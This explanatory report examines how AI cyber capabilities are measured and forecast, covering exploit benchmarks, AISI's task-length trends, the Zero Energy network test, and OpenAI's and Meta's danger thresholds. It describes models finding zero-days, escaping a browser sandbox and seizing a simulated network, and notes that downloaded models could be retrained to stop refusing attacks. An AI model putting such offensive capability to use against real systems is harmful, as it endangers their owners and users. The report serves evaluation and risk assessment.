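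Attackers and defenders wouldn't find exactly the same bugs even if they used the same model. In *HoF-Bench*, a model that found a bug in at least one of four identical passes usually missed it in another. A defender's single scan could therefore miss some bugs that an attacker has found.

### Attacks and discoveries missing from the records

Trackers see only some attacks, and they probably miss more zero-day attacks than n-day ones. Once a bug is public, defenders know what an attack on it looks like and can watch for it, but an attack through an unknown bug may go unrecognised for years. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines to observe attackers, but even those machines recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that its zero-day counts may not cover every case. N-days therefore appear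 more important partly because attacks on them are easier to detect.

The records also give little information about AI's part in discovery. Help Net Security reports that CVE entries have no standard tag for it, and that cloud companies often fix flaws AI found in their own services without requesting an entry. Attackers who find a zero-day with AI have no reason to say so, so lists of AI-found bugs consist mainly of defenders' discoveries. How often attackers exploit those bugs can't show how often they use AI to find their own. The lists also don't record which model an attacker used, so nobody can check whether models with higher benchmark scores lead to more attacks.

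Recent figures are incomplete because attacks lag behind disclosure. More than 20,000 of the vulnerabilities in Google's 2026 figures became public in July and August, so attackers had at most two months to use them before the count ended. The 0.23% is likely to rise as evidence of later attacks comes in. The figures also omit bugs that defenders have found but not yet disclosed.

The number of CVE entries also depends on how many bugs people choose to catalogue. Greig cites US government figures showing that annual submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, before AI agents could have caused most of the growth. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, published many of the entries in 2026.

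Changes in cataloguing affect the lists of exploited vulnerabilities too. Garrity attributes much of the increase since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE entries to many more flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Some of the apparent growth in attacks may therefore come from attacks that earlier records would have left out.

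## Forecasts and safety thresholds built on these measurements

Attack records come too late to guide decisions about unreleased models. Governments and AI companies have to judge those models from tests, and they often treat a score as evidence of something broader than the test measured. In July 2026, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. According to a chart caption in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench measures how well a model develops exploits "given a vulnerability", and a higher success rate indicates "greater cyber capability", which is a much broader claim.

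### From a score to a claim about harm

Turning a score into a claim about danger takes four steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| From task score to general skill | The score reflects skill | Memorised answers, faulty grading, agents that stop early |
| From general skill to discovery in real targets | A model that solves tasks with a known answer can also choose where to look and recognise an unreported flaw | The remaining bugs differ from the ones in the test |
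| From discovery to help for attackers | Attackers can get the model to do this work and couldn't easily do it without the model | Safety filters, restricted access, a good supply of n-days |
| From help to harm | Attackers use the flaw on systems that matter before defenders stop them | Fast patching, security staff who notice the attack |

There is less evidence for the later steps than for the first two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its hardest test in late 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

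A warning about n-day attacks needs fewer steps, because it doesn't depend on discovery.

### AISI's measure of task length

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how AISI turns test results into a trend by estimating how long a task a model can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks are self-contained exercises in which a model must identify and exploit a weakness, using skills such as attacking web applications or working out what a compiled program does.

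A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. AISI estimated this at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same model solved half of all one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would be an hour.

An 80% success rate could mean that the model solves every task in four out of five attempts, or that it solves four-fifths of the tasks every time and the rest never. Repeated attempts help an attacker a lot in the first case and not at all in the second. Pu and colleagues' kernel tests looked more like the second case, since extra attempts reproduced almost no further bugs.

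In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

The table also includes the doubling time that AISI calculated from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours.

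| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 minutes to eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 21 months |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so AISI's two trends would have reached eight hours in about December 2028 and August 2027. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six in every attempt. Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon precisely, because a model that could solve only 80% of all such tasks would still solve all six in a random set about a quarter of the time. AISI still concluded that both models had substantially exceeded both trends, but said it was unclear whether they marked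 a new, faster trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The larger problem is that the test's tasks are becoming too easy for recent models. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, which understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, these models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

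### Can solvable tasks support a forecast about discovery?

AISI's tasks require a model to identify a weakness, so they cover more of the discovery process than ExploitBench does. But the designers made sure each task has a solution, which makes it possible to estimate how long an expert would take.

Nobody can assign a task length in hours to an undiscovered bug. Suppose three experts search a program, and one finds a bug after ten hours while the other two give up after 40 hours each. Recording the bug as a ten-hour task would leave out 80 of the 90 hours they spent searching. If all three had given up, nobody would know whether finding a bug would take 50 hours or 5,000, or whether the program had one. A forecast that models will soon complete 100-hour tasks therefore doesn't predict which undiscovered bugs they will find.

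How long people take to solve a challenge is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for models. Cybench grades its puzzles by how quickly people solved them in competitions. In tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), three of four models solved a larger share of the hard puzzles than of the medium ones, but each solved only one hard puzzle, so this could be luck. In Irregular's tests on current software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on harder challenges, solving 14% of those predicted to be easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra followed the expected order more closely, solving 63% of the easy challenges and 30% to 39% of the others.

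Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't give a rate of discovery, because the same trend in task length can lead to very different numbers of discoveries depending on how hard a program's bugs are to find. If the bugs vary in difficulty as widely as those in the eight-bug example, a searcher ten times as capable finds only one more bug in the same time. But a small improvement could uncover hundreds in a program with many bugs that are slightly too hard for current models to find.

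AISI's trend still provides some evidence about discovery. Mythos Preview, which broke the trend, also caused more than twice as many crashes as its predecessor in Anthropic's search of OSS-Fuzz projects. But the trend may have little to do with security skill in particular, because METR's doubling time for ordinary software work is so similar. A general improvement in models would explain both trends and would probably improve discovery too, but neither trend shows by how much. AISI cautions that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how AI skills would carry over to defended systems.

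### Forecasts that have come due

AISI built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network. A model passes by gaining administrative control of the part used for research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, an easier simulation that Mythos Preview completed in April. The newer network has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a route for a model to find.

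Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the network had taken five months to build.

AISI had expected the test to last longer, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports the UK's AI minister as saying that nobody had expected a model to pass before 2027. The table lists this with AISI's other dated expectations. The first two are curves fitted to past results. AISI says they are not predictions, but a reader who extended them would have expected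 the results shown.

| Date | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Task length doubles every eight months | AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Task length doubles every 4.7 months | Two models had exceeded the trend by May |
| Before Zero Energy's first use | No model passes until 2027 | A model passed at the first attempt in 2026 |
| December 2026 | Downloadable models may have similar cyber skills in 2027 | Not yet due |

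Progress was faster than all three forecasts that have come due. AISI had even been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The three errors aren't independent, because one organisation made all the estimates and the same burst of progress left more than one of them too low. All three forecasts were about performance on tests, not how many zero-days AI would find. They give a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests, but they don't show how well anyone can forecast discovery.

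The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a bigger budget or a better scaffold could improve the results, but not of their chances against a real company. The simulated network had no security staff, AISI had switched off some standard Windows protections and the models' own safeguards, and a router error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

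The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The 23 successes show that the models are reliable on that network, but not how they would perform on others.

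### How OpenAI judged its Critical threshold

AI companies use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
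- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met either condition. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company could not rule out the Critical level after a few days of evaluations in early August and experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

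The table shows the main scored tests behind that decision. The scores come from OpenAI's launch results, OpenAI's system card and Irregular, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier ExploitBench score.

| Test | What the model works on | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known bugs, with patches | 100% | About 70%, under slightly different scoring |
| SEC-bench Pro | Known bugs, with locations | 85.4% | 79.1% |
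| ExploitGym | Known bugs, with triggering inputs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench, newer bugs | Bugs disclosed from June to August 2026, with patches | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled programs do | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Flaws in real software, all but one of them zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Current products, through new or known flaws | 38% | 15% |
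| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Attacks with many stages | 59% | 27% |

Four of the eight tests start from already disclosed bugs, and SRE-Bench requires no vulnerability. Scores on these five tests can't show that a model meets a definition based on zero-days. They can support the decision only if skill at exploiting known bugs transfers to finding new ones.

The older known-bug tests were also a poor guide to how much Astra had improved. Astra scored 1.1 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench Pro and 1.4 times as high on ExploitGym, but 2.5 times as high on FrontierCyber and ten times as high on Sandbox Bench. The ratios differ partly because a score of 79% leaves little room for a later model to do better. The factor of ten is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of Sandbox Bench's 22 challenges and Astra solved ten. Still, someone who had only the ExploitGym scores would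 have expected a smaller improvement on unknown flaws.

One known-bug test accidentally produced direct evidence that Astra could find new vulnerabilities. While working on the newer V8 bugs, it found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

#### The tests on hardened targets

The closest match to the first condition is a pair of trials that OpenAI's own experts ran on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the search.

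Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release. This took another 12 hours. In the kernel trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

These trials tested discovery in hardened software without expert guidance, as the definition requires, but they covered two targets, and the definition refers to "many" systems. Sandbox Bench adds ten solved challenges, though OpenAI says its internal security doesn't depend on that layer of software alone. Irregular's tests also uncovered zero-days, including one in a browser's JavaScript engine. However, that test ran with the browser's sandbox off, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

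OpenAI and Irregular seem to disagree about whether Astra can break hardened systems. Different test conditions could explain this, since Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. They may also define "hardened" differently. Without an agreed list of systems, or a number that counts as "many", OpenAI had to decide for itself when the evidence was enough.

Zero Energy later provided outside evidence on the second condition, because Astra got into a defended network when given only a goal. The network had no security staff and the router error gave Astra a head start, so this evidence supports OpenAI's rating but doesn't settle it.

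OpenAI has also had to change its tests as models improved. It used capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench to test for the High level, one step below Critical, but has dropped both because models' scores had reached the maximum. It may drop ExploitBench next, since Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested.

### What Meta's tests could show about Cyber 2

Meta's Frontier AI Framework has a similar threshold. A model reaches "Cyber 2" if it can automatically discover critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploit them before defenders find and patch them. It reaches "Cyber 1" if it can automatically take over a company-sized network that follows good security practice.

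Meta applied these thresholds to Code World Model, a relatively small coding model that it planned to let anyone download. None of the tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* required a zero-day. Meta used a multiple-choice test of security knowledge and three practical tests, which allowed the model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge.

| Practical test | Code World Model | Three other downloadable models |
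|---|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles | 10 of 40 | 7 to 11 |
| Practice machines from the website Hack The Box | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Meta's private exploit-writing challenges | 1 of 12 | 1 or 2 |

Low scores are more informative here than high ones would have been. On the practice machines, Meta told each model what kinds of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result and let it continue. A model that can't take over a machine with that much help is unlikely to discover and exploit critical flaws in well-secured software without help.

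This reasoning holds only if the tests showed what the model could do. Meta lists construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) as a limitation of its tests. It calls the tests useful stand-ins that leave out long attacks, cloud systems and realistic company networks, and says the results may understate the models' abilities because the models had only two basic tools. Anyone who downloads the model could also retrain it to stop refusing to attack systems, but Meta didn't try this.

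Meta argued mainly that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add much risk because it did about as well as, or worse than, models that were already public. Meta could argue this without knowing how Cybench scores relate to finding zero-days, but it had to assume that a model with similar scores on these tests is no better at discovery. Qwen3.7-Max shows how that assumption can fail. It found more web flaws than two rivals but fewer bugs in C and C++ programs. Comparing each new model with the latest public ones could also let the accepted level of risk rise with every release.

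### Models that put a number on the harm

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built cyber risk models to estimate how much harm attackers could do with an AI model, given its scores on Cybench and BountyBench. Nobody has measured how those scores relate to losses from attacks, so experts estimate how an AI model with a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combines the estimates.

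The calculation behind such a model is simple:

yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. Experts then judge that an AI model with a certain score would raise the number of criminals by half, double the attempts each one makes, raise the success rate to 7.5%, and leave the cost of each success unchanged. The estimate rises 4.5-fold, to $45 million.

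Multiplying the factors quickly increases the uncertainty. If the experts are 90% sure that their estimate of each of the four factors is no more than three times too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the 90% range for the combined estimate spans a factor of nine in each direction. For the $45 million estimate, that is roughly $5 million to $400 million. If the experts tend to err in the same direction on every factor, for instance because they all overrate the benchmark, the range could span up to a factor of 81 in each direction.

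A government can't use a range like that to estimate how much harm to expect. More benchmark questions would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the experts' guesses about what attackers would do with the model. The benchmark matters most for the success rate. BountyBench is a better guide to discovery than Cybench because it has separate detection tasks.

Such a model is more useful for comparing assumptions. If one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers and another thinks it will have no effect, their estimates differ by a factor of two, and both can see why. A benchmark score alone, or a label such as Critical, would not show this disagreement.

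### Whether to act on stand-in scores

A weak test can still justify precautions when missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a company thinks there is a 4% chance that its new model can find and exploit zero-days in hardened systems. Releasing such a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent that harm but have downsides equivalent to 5 units, so they are worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%. At 4%, the company would not use them.

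Now suppose that 90% of dangerous models pass a certain known-bug benchmark, but so do 30% of harmless ones. If the company's model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.3) ≈ 11%

The company should now add safeguards, even though the model is eight times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its August announcement. It tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it had more than three weeks to gather evidence before deciding that Astra had reached that level.

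Waiting for better evidence can delay action by months, because the results of a live search take time to confirm, whereas benchmarks give results in days. AISI's recent estimates of progress have repeatedly been too low, which strengthens the case for acting early.

In the same calculation, eight out of nine alarms raised by a pass on the stand-in test would be false. If the safeguards cost 15 units instead of 5, the 11% chance that an alarm is true would no longer justify them. Safeguards also affect defenders, who need a model to do much of the same work as attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate security work, and it initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

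The 90% and 30% figures are invented. Nobody can measure the real ones, because too few models have been tested on both a benchmark and a search for new flaws. A company that bases its threshold on a benchmark is therefore guessing at the error rates that determine whether the threshold makes sense.

A low exploit score can also mislead, with worse consequences. A policy that relied on these scores would have treated Claude Opus 4.6 as a minor risk, even though an attacker could have had a human expert exploit flaws like those the model found in Firefox.
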